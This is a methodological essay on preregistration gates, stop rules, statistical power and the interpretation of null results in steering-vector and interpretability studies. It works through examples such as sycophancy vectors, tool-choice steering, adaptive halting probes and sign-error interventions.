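Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The team therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until they all changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11.

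To pass, the real vector had to beat all three kinds of direction on two measures, at the 1% level after correcting for multiple comparisons. The measures were the average effect over 128 test items and the seventh-smallest effect, which was included because a good average can hide harm to some items. On the average effect, none of the other 640 directions matched the vector, but four of the 320 swapped ones did, which was enough for it to fail. On the seventh-smallest effect, the vector failed against all three kinds.

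This verdict would mean little if no vector could pass, so the team registered a further study with 512 test items and 999 directions of each kind. Their positive control was a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. For comparison, they used a vector for reducing toxicity, which they predicted would do less well.

| Model | Behaviour | Margin (above zero is a pass) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
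| Qwen3-14B | French | 39.70 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxicity | −0.94 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 2.81 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxicity | 0.88 | Pass |

The test can therefore be passed in two different models, and French did better than toxicity in both. But the passes are fragile, because none of the three survived a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10. The swapped-pair comparison assumes that, without a real effect, either side of a pair is equally likely to come out ahead. If Γ has its usual meaning, a value of 1.10 allows one side to come out ahead with a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%.

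Switching to French is also a much larger change than becoming slightly less sycophantic, so a pass there does not show that the test can detect a moderate effect. Luo and colleagues partly checked whether it can, using artificial directions with known alignment to the most effective direction. The average effect was large enough to detect at an alignment of 0.20 but not at 0.15, and the real sycophancy vector's alignment was 0.154. The check used fewer comparison directions and a different threshold, so its results don't carry over exactly, but it suggests that a vector with a real effect could easily fail. The negative verdict on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence against the vector.

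The choice of random control strongly affects how hard the test is. Ordinary random directions, which have a cosine similarity of about zero to the real vector, had 26% of its effect on average. Directions with a similarity of about 0.3 had 73%. Beating ordinary random directions therefore shows that the vector is better than an unrelated one, but many other directions may work nearly as well.

The swapped directions had the opposite problem because some were too similar to the real vector. About a quarter had a similarity to it above 0.5, and all four that matched its effect were above 0.8. The pairs' differences share a common component, so a random set of swaps often produces a direction close to the original or its reverse. The vector failed partly because the test compared it with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues left the registered verdict unchanged and recommend reporting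 these similarities alongside it.

### The price of many conditions

Every added check is another chance for a real effect to fail. If a real effect passes each of ten independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all of them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To have a 95% chance of passing all ten, it would have to pass each one about 99.5% of the time.

| Independent checks, each passed 95% of the time | Chance of passing all |
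|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

Real checks are rarely independent. The chance of passing all ten stays at 95% if they always fail together, but falls to 50% if no two ever do.

Li and Li use a rule with ten conditions, all of which must be met. In their test, a model chooses between calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. They steer the model when a trigger detects a particular error, such as calling a tool when it should decline. The intervention can change this error to the correct action or to another wrong one, and it can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones.

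Let N be the number of errors of this kind, A the number that move to the correct action, and O the number that move to another wrong action. Then

target gain = (A − O) / N

hit rate = A / (A + O)

| Conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | N is at least 30 |
| 2 and 3 | The target gain is above zero, for both the estimate and the lower end of its 95% interval |
| 4 | The gain beats 59 random directions at the 5% level |
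| 5 and 6 | The hit rate is above 50%, for both the estimate and the lower end of its interval |
| 7 and 8 | The intervention breaks at most 5% of correct decisions, for both the estimate and the upper end of its interval |
| 9 | A run at zero strength matches the unmodified model exactly |
| 10 | The run has no structural failure |

Only conditions 1, 9 and 10 are outcome-neutral gates. The others are parts of the pass bar.

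Several conditions overlap. Conditions 2 and 5 are equivalent, because a gain above zero and a hit rate above 50% each occur exactly when A is larger than O. Li and Li point this out but state that conditions 3 and 6, which use the intervals, are not equivalent. They say they build both intervals by resampling the errors 10,000 times and taking percentiles. The gain is positive in a resample exactly when the hit rate is above 50%, so if both intervals use the same resamples, conditions 3 and 6 should pass or fail together except in rare borderline cases. Conditions 2, 5 and 7 add little, because an estimate normally passes whenever its whole interval does.

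That leaves about six distinct requirements. The checks on the code should almost always pass if the code works, so the 60% figure does not apply. Whether a real effect passes depends mainly on whether the interval for the hit rate stays above 50%.

| Model | Errors | Moved to the correct action | Moved to another wrong action | Hit rate | Lower end of interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
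| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 73% | 60% | Pass |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 58% | 46% | Fail |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 63% | 44% | Fail |

If the true hit rates equal the observed ones, then with the same numbers of moved decisions, Qwen3-8B would pass this requirement about 96% of the time, and each of the other two models about a quarter of the time. Li and Li calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 58% requires about 245 moved decisions, and Qwen3-4B had 64. They therefore describe the two failures as insufficient evidence, not as proof that the intervention cannot work.

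The limit on broken decisions has the opposite weakness, because an intervention can meet it by doing almost nothing. On Qwen3-8B, the trigger fired on only six of the 211 correct decisions, and none of the six broke. Resampling data without any broken decisions always gives zero, so the upper end of the interval was zero and condition 8 could not fail. A more suitable interval for the six decisions allows a true rate of up to 39%. On Gemma, the intervention broke one of the 11 correct decisions it touched, or 9%, but still met the 5% limit because the calculation included the decisions it did not touch.

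Li and Li disclose this and say that their rule covers damage only across all correct decisions. To show with 95% confidence that damage is below 5% among the decisions the intervention affects, a study would need at least 59 such decisions with none broken, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. None of the three models had that many, so a gate on side effects should also require a minimum number of affected decisions.

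### Where to set the thresholds

Researchers can choose thresholds by testing cases where they already know the right answer. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, trained small models to turn sentences such as "Mary loves John" into formulas that record who does what to whom. For known cases, they built some models that use this information, others that contain it but can hardly use it, and others trained on scrambled answers. They used these controls to set their thresholds and gates, which they froze before interpreting the models they wanted to study.

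They then compared the full procedure with simpler ones on 41 cases of known status. In 34 of these, the model did not use the signal in question:

| Evidence required for a causal claim | False causal claims out of 34 |
|---|---|
| A decodable signal | 13 |
| An effect of an intervention, without gates | 7 |
| The full procedure, with gates | 1 |

The full procedure also recognised all seven cases of real causal use and gave no verdict on six of the 41. The gates therefore reduced false claims without missing a real effect in this set, but seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true detection rate of 65%. Cao and Wang also tried 729 combinations of thresholds and other settings. Their two main conclusions held in all 487 combinations that classified every calibration control correctly. The procedure was weakest at distinguishing signals that a model uses from signals that it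 only contains.

A significance threshold can be impossible or nearly impossible to reach if a test uses too few random directions. With B random directions, the smallest possible p-value for a single comparison is 1/(B + 1). An initial screen by Luo and colleagues used 100 directions of each of three kinds, and correcting for three comparisons raised the minimum to 3/101, or about 0.03. No vector could have passed at the 1% level, however strong its effect. With 320 directions of each kind, the minimum is 3/321, or 0.0093, just under the 1% threshold.

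One of Xun's early gates required a similarity of 0.7 between the model's activations for two kinds of evidence. Activations from worlds of the same family averaged only 0.431, so even closely related worlds would often have failed. The measured values, 0.061 to 0.068, would have failed a much more lenient threshold too, but the gate would also have rejected a value of 0.5, which is above the average for related worlds.

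Minimum sample sizes should be based on the precision that the verdict needs. Li and Li required at least 30 errors, but an intervention usually moves only some of the errors, and even 30 moved decisions would give a 95% interval of about 18 percentage points either side of a 50% hit rate. Gemma passed this gate with 96 errors, of which only 27 moved. A better gate would have used calibration data to predict how many decisions the intervention would move and compared that with the number needed for a verdict.

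A strict minimum can also make whether a study continues depend on how the data happened to be split. Li and Li stopped work on an eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, because one split had 29 correctly answered reference cases instead of the required 30. When they re-split the same data in 30 different ways, the model qualified in 17. Balancing the rare cases across the splits, or setting the minimum for the whole pool before splitting it, would reduce the effect of chance.

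In the invented study, the researcher could test her whole set of gates before the freeze. She would draw many samples of prompts from her calibration data, run the French vector through every gate on each sample, and count how often it passes them all. If a vector she knows works passes only 60% of the time, she can still drop redundant gates, relax thresholds or collect more prompts.

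## Stop rules, and why a stop before the outcome is not a refutation

When a gate fails, the researcher can end the study, repair the experiment, or carry on and interpret the outcome anyway. By then she has put work into the study and probably hopes for a particular answer, so it is better to decide beforehand. A stop rule is a registered rule for when a study, or a branch of it, ends.

What readers can learn about the hypothesis from a stop depends on what the researcher had seen at that point:

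| Stop | What she has seen | Evidence about the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to launch | Preliminary checks | Usually none |
| Stop at a gate on calibration data | Calibration results | None if the gate is outcome-neutral, some if it measures the effect itself |
| Stop during outcome collection | Part of the held-out outcome | Whatever the partial data show, allowing for the reason she stopped |
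| Bar on follow-up work | The whole held-out outcome | The full result |

A bar on follow-up work takes effect after the result is in, so it cannot bias that result. It limits what the researcher does or claims next. One example is Raj's rule against choosing a new setting after a failure. Another comes from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of agents that keep querying a tool after judging its results useless. The researchers had to withdraw their claim about the intervention if the first hypothesis failed in two of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but this rule was not triggered.

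*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a pilot study in which both registered hypotheses failed. They concerned a model's confidence when a user argues for a wrong answer. The first predicted that the model's stated confidence would rise, but it fell by 0.17. The second predicted that an internal signal would forecast correct answers better than stated confidence does, but the advantage was only 0.06 and its interval included zero. The registered verdict for this case was to continue with no surviving hypothesis. The researchers did so and labelled all later work as exploratory, except for two further registered studies.

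### Testing before all the data are in

A registered rule matters most for a stop during outcome collection, because the researcher can see which way the result is going. Suppose the researcher in the invented study scores her 200 held-out prompts in five batches of 40. After each batch she tests all the data so far at the 5% level, and she stops as soon as a test is significant. If steering does nothing, she has five chances of a false positive instead of one.

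Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Her tests overlap, because each includes all the earlier batches. If xᵢ is the standardised result of batch i, the test statistic after k batches is

zₖ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / √k

and the correlation between the statistics after j and k batches, with j smaller than k, is √(j/k). The last two tests have a correlation of 0.89, so the fifth adds little new risk. Taking these correlations into account brings the overall false-positive rate down to about 14%.

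| Equally spaced tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of tests, she would eventually get a significant result for a useless vector. The second row matters most in this field, because a researcher whose result just misses significance can often use a program to generate another 200 prompts. If she plans to do so only after a miss, her false-positive rate is 8% even before she runs the first test. Stopping on a significant result also tends to exaggerate the estimated effect, since she is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up.

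Sequential designs let her look early without this inflation. Pocock's design makes every test equally strict, so with five looks she needs a p-value below about 0.016 at each. The O'Brien–Fleming design starts very strict and relaxes later, with thresholds for five looks of about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. Only a very large effect ends the study after the first batch, and the final test is almost as lenient as an ordinary one. Both designs keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

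A third method doesn't require her to fix the number of looks. After each prompt she multiplies a running total L, which starts at 1, by p₁(x)/p₀(x), the probability of the new result under the predicted effect divided by its probability under no effect. If there is no effect, the average of this factor is

Σ p₀(x) · p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1

so the average of L does not grow, whenever she stops. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. She may therefore stop and claim an effect whenever L reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of no more than 5%. If the predicted effect is real, L typically reaches 20 with fewer prompts than a fixed sample would need. If there is no effect, L will probably never reach 20, so the registration should also set a maximum number of prompts.

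A researcher who stops because the early results look hopeless may miss a real effect, though she does not create a false positive. Even when the full study would detect a real effect 80% of the time, the results after the first of five batches point the wrong way about one time in ten. She should register the stopping rule and report the partial data, because they are outcomes she has seen.

Most steering studies can avoid these complications by scoring all their prompts once, since scoring a few hundred prompts takes little time. Sequential designs are worth the effort when each outcome takes a lot of time or money to obtain, for example when people rate the responses or an agent works for an hour on each task.

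### The experiment that Pinto did not launch

Pinto found that a steering vector often needs a different strength when a model works as an agent than when it chats, but the measurements did not show why. The agent prompts contained the same task instruction as the chat prompts, word for word. However, they used ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. They were also 3.3 to 5.1 times as long and lacked the chat prompt's line encouraging the model to comply. Any of these differences could have contributed to the shift.

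To test whether the format causes the shift, the next experiment would have edited the format, kept the task information the same, and measured whether the shift changed. Pinto registered the design and estimated that the agent responses would cost about $205. Before spending anything, the project had to pass a free check of whether the planned edits could be ranked using a readout from forward passes alone, in which a model processes a prompt without generating a response.

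The check covered six settings, each combining a model family with a readout horizon, and none contained a rankable case. The planning program therefore blocked the experiment from launching. According to Pinto, the experiment had the money and statistical power it needed and lacked only a readout that could rank the edits.

The check also included a placebo, an edit with no content. If the check rejects the placebo, the fault is probably in the reference reading used for comparison. If it accepts the placebo but rejects a real edit, the real edit has probably removed information. The placebo distinguished these two failures in all six settings. From "0 of 6" alone, a researcher would not have known whether to repair the readout or redesign the edits.

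The registration's fallback was to run the causal part of the experiment without a forecast, which required usable results from at least two model families. After the six results were in, Pinto tried four repairs to the reference reading, but under the conservative rule each gave usable results from only one family. Using only the first readout horizon would have given two, but Pinto rejected that option because it meant choosing the horizon after seeing which one passed.

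The plan for the paper also included two figures for this experiment, each with a version to use if the result was null. Pinto withdrew both figures instead of printing the null versions. Readers would have taken a graph of intervals that include zero to mean that someone had measured the shift after each edit and found no change, when nobody had measured it. The check gave no evidence about whether the format causes the shift. It did show that the readout was unusable on this set of models from 2024, although the one newer model in the project behaved differently.

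### An arm that ran and halted at its gate

Another arm of the same project got much further. A language model normally caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Under steering, the cache carries altered activations into later turns, and one published account attributes incoherent text in long exchanges to this. Pinto's agents recomputed everything at every turn, so the cache could not explain the shift, but this did not show what reusing the cache would do. The new arm ran one model with the cache reused across turns and with everything recomputed at each turn, and generated 7,400 responses under each condition.

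The first gate required both conditions to cover the same items. One covered 200 and the other 199, so the gate failed and Pinto did not score the main questions. The registration did not allow a failed gate to be reported as a finding that the cache makes no difference, and Pinto does not claim this.

The gate was stricter than it needed to be. Comparing the 199 shared items would have dropped one item in 200, which can change a rate by only about half a percentage point. Some caution is justified because the treatment could cause an item to go missing, for example if reusing the cache made that run fail. A registration can deal with this by allowing a few missing items and scoring them in the way least favourable to the hypothesis.

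The unlaunched experiment produced no outcomes, so a later attempt can start fresh. The halted arm produced 14,800 responses, and anyone who now relaxes the gate and scores them has to convince readers that the new gate does not depend on what the responses contain.

### A gate that kept a test set closed

*Resample or Reroute?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) studies when a system should ask the same language model again and when it should switch to a different one, given code that passes the visible tests but may still be wrong. The paper is about choosing between models rather than their internals, but it includes the same kind of test with and without a gate.

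The first version had no gate on the calibration data. Of the 165 accepted answers there, 66 were wrong, and neither option corrected any of them. The two options therefore always had equal value, which left the method no differences to learn from, and it chose the default option every time on the test data. Chen had used up a test set of 137 tasks on a result that could not show whether the information available to the method was useful.

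For the next version, Chen registered a gate. The calibration data had to contain at least 25 cases where switching models did better and at least 25 where asking again did better, with each group drawn from at least 20 tasks. The groups had 23 and 22 cases, each from 19 tasks, so Chen stopped without fitting anything and left the outcomes for 211 development tasks and 405 test tasks unopened.

The exact minimum of 20 tasks is somewhat arbitrary, but lowering it to 19 after the count came up one short would have made it useless as a limit. In the calibration counts, the two options differed in only 45 of 895 cases, and even a perfect selector would have beaten the policy of always switching in 22, or 2.5% of all cases. This bounds the possible benefit on these data, but it doesn't show whether a selector could have found those 22 cases.

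### How far a stop should change belief

By Bayes' rule, a stop changes the odds on a hypothesis by a single factor:

odds after the stop = odds before × P(stop | hypothesis true) / P(stop | hypothesis false)

Suppose a researcher gives her hypothesis a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. If her French vector would fail 30% of the time whether or not the agreement vector works, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.30 = 1, and her belief stays at 50%. If a different gate would stop the study 20% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 40% of the time when it is false, a stop multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. The odds become 1 to 2, so her belief falls to 33%.

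| What happened | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral gate failed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| A gate failed that a real effect makes easier to pass | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| A gate failed that a real effect makes harder to pass | 0.40 | 0.20 | 67% |
| A completed test with 80% power found no effect | 0.20 | 0.95 | 17% |

Gates on the code, the judge and the number of usable prompts are usually neutral or close to it. A rule that ends the study if no setting reaches a minimum effect on the selection split is not neutral, and can be far from it. In the invented study, each score had a standard error of about 2.35 percentage points. Suppose the rule required agreement to fall by at least 5 points. A setting that truly lowers agreement by 8 points would miss that minimum about 10% of the time, and a setting with no effect would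 miss it about 98% of the time. Suppose also that the hypothesis says one particular setting has this 8-point effect and the other 39 have none. If the settings' errors are independent, those 39 are equally likely to miss whether or not the hypothesis is true, so they don't change the factor. The factor is then about 0.10, and a stop lowers a belief of 50% to 9%.

A stop before the held-out outcome can count heavily against a hypothesis if the researcher stopped because the effect was missing from her calibration data. The evidence comes from those data, so she should report the calibration scores as well as the stop. This evidence applies only to the version of the hypothesis she assumed in her calculation, with an effect of 8 points at one of her 40 settings. If the true effect is 3 points, she is much more likely to miss it in calibration.

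A gate can also favour one answer even if its criterion doesn't refer to the effect. To measure a shift, Pinto needed both midpoints to lie within the range of steering strengths that still produce usable results. A positive shift places the agent's midpoint at a higher strength, closer to the top of that range. In all five cases Pinto examined, the measurable range extended less far above zero than below it, and the one clear positive shift was at 88.5% of its upper limit. The scarcity of positive shifts in the results is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. If anything, a model that drops out at this check is slightly more likely to have a positive shift, as in the third row of the table.

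These probabilities are guesses unless the researcher estimates them. When she tries out her gates with the French vector before the freeze, she can also run random vectors through them. If both are stopped about equally often, she has good reason to call the gates neutral.

### The hypothesis and the instrument

Even a completed test does not examine a hypothesis by itself. The prediction follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the vector points in the right direction, the strength is sufficient and the judge can recognise the behaviour. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, A for the assumptions and E for the predicted effect:

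if H and A, then E

no E, therefore not both H and A

Logic alone can't determine which of the two is false. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and probability partly resolves it. Suppose the researcher gives H a 50% chance and A an 80% chance, considers them independent, and expects the effect exactly when both are true. The chance of seeing no effect is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. If she sees no effect, her belief in H falls from 50% to 17%, and her belief in A from 80% to 67%. Her belief in the hypothesis falls further because she was more confident in the instrument to begin with.

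If she had given A only a 50% chance, her belief in H would have fallen to 33%. Gates test A before she sees the outcome. Passing them raises her confidence in the instrument, so a later null result is stronger evidence against H. A failed gate is evidence against A, but her belief in H doesn't change, because she considers A and H independent.

*Before the Choice* (2026) describes a completed test of whether a probe could use a model's activations to read information about the option the model did not choose. The test had 293 pairs of cases from 200 families, which met the registered minimums, and the model had passed a check that it could do the task. The probe performed close to chance, far below a baseline that used the text and the observed choice. The researchers closed the hypothesis as not met, but the test left the question open.

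Two explanations remained. The information may not have been accessible in the activations under those conditions, or it may have been there but the probe could not read it. The researchers designed a follow-up to distinguish between them and did not present it as a retry of the failed test. They treated the test set as used up, so they could not use it to choose a better probe.

### When studies keep stopping

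A run of stopped studies can lower belief in a hypothesis even if each stop has little effect, because the factors from independent stops multiply. Ten stops with a factor of 1 leave a belief of 50% unchanged, but ten with a factor of 0.9, which nobody would notice in a single study, have a combined factor of 0.35 and lower that belief to 26%. A researcher who calls her gates neutral should be more careful about that claim as the stops accumulate.

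The multiplication is valid only if the stops are independent. Pinto's six settings share model families and readout horizons, and a single deficient reference reading could make several of them fail. If all six failed for the same reason, they would provide little more evidence than one failure.

Repeated stops do count against the method. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that a technique can test hypotheses of this kind, and expects a study to stop at a gate 20% of the time if it can and 60% of the time if it can't. After three independent stops, that chance falls to about 13%. The funder then has a good reason to stop paying for such studies, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The stops also count against any claim that depends on the method working, such as a claim that steering is a practical way to control the behaviour.

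Restarting a study repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive if the researcher looks at outcomes before deciding whether to stop. If four studies stop at neutral gates and the fifth runs to completion on data that nobody has opened, the false-positive rate is still 5%, because she has tested the outcome only once. If she looked at the outcome each time and used a failed gate as an excuse to discard any result she disliked, five independent attempts would give her a 23% chance of a false positive. Readers can't distinguish these cases if she publishes only the last study, so the earlier registrations and the reasons for stopping need to be public.

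### Starting again after a stop

After a stop, the researcher may explore her calibration data freely to find out what went wrong. To test the revised idea, she needs a new registration and a test set she has not opened. She can use the original test set after a pre-outcome stop, since none of its outcomes have influenced her, but she needs new data after a completed test. The new registration should also say what stopped the old study and which gates she has changed, because otherwise she could keep loosening a gate until it passes.

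Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, went through the whole sequence. The study is about when a model should halt its own computation, not about stop rules for research. Ouro-1.4B is a looped language model, which runs the same block of layers several times, here up to four. If the answer has settled after two loops, stopping there saves half the computation. Ouro has a built-in signal for when to stop, and Pagadala tested whether a separately trained probe could save more.

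At first, a threshold qualified if it lowered accuracy on the development data by at most one percentage point. For the study to continue, the probe had to save at least 0.02 more of the four-loop budget than the built-in signal. It saved 0.024 less than the signal, so the study stopped without opening the test set. This gate was not neutral, because it measured the advantage the study was testing for.

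Pagadala then explored the development data and found that the result depended on how the thresholds were chosen. Under a stricter rule, where the upper 95% bound on the accuracy loss also had to be within one point, the probe saved 0.053 more than the built-in signal, and it saved more in all five divisions of the data. Since this finding came from a search for what had gone wrong, it needed a separate test.

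The new registration named one primary comparison under the stricter rule. To pass, the probe needed an advantage of at least 0.02 with a 95% interval above zero, and an accuracy loss of at most one point on each of three benchmarks. The test set had 8,517 questions, including 4,750 from those benchmarks. Another 5,870 questions had already been used in a report on the first study, so the protocol barred using them to make any choice.

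The program that opened the test set first checked the hashes of the registration and the frozen settings, then created a marker file. It would not run if the marker already existed, and this check blocked a second run that Pagadala later started by mistake. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models trained on fluid motion, used a similar lock on its later test sets. Its code would not open a sealed set unless the registration for that set was committed and unmodified.

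On the sealed questions, the probe saved 0.053 more of the budget than the built-in signal (interval 0.049 to 0.057) and stayed within the accuracy limit on all three benchmarks, so it passed. Most of this advantage came from one benchmark, though, and the probe's settings also lowered accuracy more, by an average of 0.39 points compared with 0.08 for the built-in signal. The savings are estimates from stored full-length runs, not measured running times.

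The probe also was not shown to outperform a much simpler method that needs no training and measures how much the model's answer probabilities change from one loop to the next. The difference was 0.001 (interval −0.004 to 0.007). On one of two benchmarks from outside the development data, the probe lost 3.26 points of accuracy, more than three times the limit.

Pagadala also ran the original comparison on the sealed questions as a secondary analysis. Under the first rule for choosing thresholds, the probe again saved 0.022 less than the built-in signal (interval 0.018 to 0.026), although most of the thresholds chosen this way exceeded the accuracy limit on these new questions. The decision to stop that comparison early was therefore correct, and the later success came from a different comparison.

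## What a null result on held-out data shows

A study can pass its gates, run to completion and find no effect, yet provide little evidence against its hypothesis. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, calls treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect the most dangerous error in reading clinical trials. Altman and Bland gave the standard warning in the BMJ in 1995: "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Tanboga cites Freiman and colleagues (1978), who found that only 6% of 71 trials reported as negative had at least a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement.

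A null result counts against a hypothesis only if the test would probably have come out differently had the hypothesis been true. Whether it would have depends on the amount of data and on whether the intervention and the measurement could have shown the effect.

### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. Suppose a researcher steers a model on 100 prompts, leaves it unsteered on 100 others, and compares how often each group shows the behaviour. If both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

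√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

The result is significant at the 5% level if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that line 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 7.1 ≈ 20 percentage points

A vector that lowered the rate from 50% to 40% would be a substantial finding, and this test would miss it about 70% of the time.

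| Prompts in each arm | Smallest change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

When steering leaves most answers unchanged, scoring the same prompts with and without it requires far fewer prompts than scoring two separate groups. In the invented study, 22 of 200 answers changed, which gave a standard error of about 2.35 points for the difference in scores. Two separate groups of 200 would have given 5 points. Pairing therefore reduced the smallest change the study could detect with 80% power from 14 points to 6.6.

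### The smallest effect of interest

A power calculation should use the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would matter for the hypothesis. Tanboga interprets a trial by comparing its confidence interval with this value, and illustrates the method with three invented trials, none of which has a significant result. The examples use the hazard ratio, which is the rate of bad outcomes with treatment divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 0.80 or lower would matter to patients.

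| Patients | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Could the treatment still prevent 20% of bad outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.78 (0.52 to 1.18) | Yes |
| 8,000 | 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) | No |
| 12,000 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03) | No |

The small trial provides almost no evidence about the treatment, while the two large ones provide evidence against it. Tanboga calls the trial with 8,000 patients "negative" because it rules out a useful benefit but not harm, and the one with 12,000 "neutral" because it rules out both. But with Tanboga's own example of 1.25 as the ratio at which harm starts to matter, both intervals rule out harm. Readers therefore need the interval and the margins as well as the label.

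An equivalence test makes this comparison formal. The researcher chooses a margin m and tests whether she can reject both an effect of m or more in the predicted direction and one of m or more in the other. With a measured effect d and standard error SE, she needs

(m − d)/SE > 1.645 and (m + d)/SE > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −m and m. In the invented study, agreement fell by 3 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 6.9. She can claim that any effect of her vector is smaller than 8 points, but not that it is smaller than 5. Someone who thinks a 5-point fall would matter can fairly call this result inconclusive. If 11% of answers change, she would need about 380 paired prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point effect when the true effect is zero. An unpaired test would need about 1,700 prompts in each arm.

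Missing a pass bar is only weak evidence against an effect of that size. Her bar required a measured fall of at least 8 points, and a vector with a true effect of exactly 8 would miss it half the time. Learning only that the result missed the bar would lower a 50% belief in an 8-point effect to 33%. The interval is stronger evidence because it lies entirely below 8.

Some researchers calculate power after the study, using the effect they observed. Tanboga calls this a fallacy because it only restates the p-value. A result exactly at the 5% threshold gives 50% power, whatever the sample size. In the invented study, the observed fall of 3 points gives a power of about 25%, which makes the test look weak, but the test had about 94% power to detect the 8-point effect she was looking for.

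### Zero events

An outcome that never occurs in a test can still have a true rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 72 trials it is about 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues report such a result in their study of sign errors. They steered Llama-3.3-70B away from minus signs and checked 72 determinant calculations in which it had correctly written a plus. None changed, and they describe the direction as "surgical" there. However, 18 of the 72 cases came from discovery data, and the 54 held-out cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 5.4%. The team also intervened on only one sign at a time. If they steered throughout solutions with 20 such signs each, and every sign had an independent 4% chance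 of breaking, more than half of the solutions would contain at least one new error.

### How much a null should change belief

The rule for updating on a stopped study also applies to a completed one. If a test has a false-positive rate of 5%, a null result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by (1 − power)/0.95.

| Power | A 50% belief after a null | A 50% belief after a positive result |
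|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

One null result from a test with 90% power provides as much evidence against an effect as 13 independent nulls from tests with 20% power. A null result from a small study is therefore hardly informative, even though a positive result can be. The last column assumes that the researcher did not choose her setting using the same data.

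### A recipe that worked in Llama but not in Phi-4

Agarwal and colleagues also report a null result that is informative because the same intervention worked in another model. At two late layers of each model, they subtracted the direction associated with writing a minus sign. At a strength of 3, this flipped 13 of 14 held-out integration errors in which Llama had wrongly written a minus sign. In Phi-4, it flipped only 3 of 68 such errors on integration (95% interval about 1% to 12%) and 5 of 122 on determinants (about 1% to 9%).

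Llama's 13 of 14 was the best result in any model. On determinants, the recipe flipped 42 of 121 signs (35%) in Llama. The contrast with Phi-4's 4% is smaller there, but it is based on many more cases.

The team had predicted this failure. A prediction of no effect needs especially good checks, because a broken experiment would also show no effect. The same recipe flipped between 24% and 93% of such errors in the other four models, depending on the model and task. In Phi-4, it reduced the lead of the wrongly written minus over the plus by an average of 9.0 on determinants, twice as much as in Llama. The intervention therefore had a large effect in the intended direction, but the sign stayed the same.

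The authors offer two reasons, both from exploratory work on their discovery data. One is that Phi-4 starts with a much larger lead. Leads are on a logarithmic scale, so a lead of x means odds of eˣ to one for the written sign. Phi-4's median lead on determinants was 17.8, or odds of more than 50 million to one. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, typical medians were between 5.5 and 7.5, or odds of a few hundred to about 1,800 to one. Steering cut Phi-4's lead to about 58% of its original size. In the median case, that leaves a lead of about 10, or odds of about 30,000 to one for the wrong sign. The only two discovery cases that flipped had the smallest initial leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

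The other reason is redundancy. On determinants, about 15 layers in Phi-4 push towards the sign the model writes, and the two layers that the team steered account for only 19% of that push. After the team changed those two, the remaining layers still produced the same sign.

The evidence for redundancy is less convincing. When the team replaced the output of all 15 layers with averages, the lead fell by only 1.3 out of 17.8. If those layers were responsible for most of the lead, removing them should have reduced it much more. Other parts of the model may compensate, or the averages may preserve some of the effect, since a layer that nearly always pushes towards minus will also do so on average. On integration problems, removing late layers increased the lead, which the team doesn't explain. They also suggest that layers which amplify an already chosen sign resist steering, but Llama, which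 they class as a pure amplifier, was among the easiest models to steer.

In the discovery data, single-layer steering of Phi-4 at a strength of 12 did flip 12 of 57 determinant errors and 29 of 40 integration errors, while random directions had almost no effect. So the direction does influence the sign, and the null result applies only to the strengths in the registered test, which went up to 3.

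The null result is evidence against the assumption that locating a mechanism makes it steerable. That assumption covers every located mechanism, so one sound counterexample is enough to refute it. By the team's measure, Phi-4 was the best-localised of the five models, with the lead peaking in the last quarter of the network in 97% of confirmed determinant errors and all confirmed integration errors. The null result does not show that the mechanism is absent.

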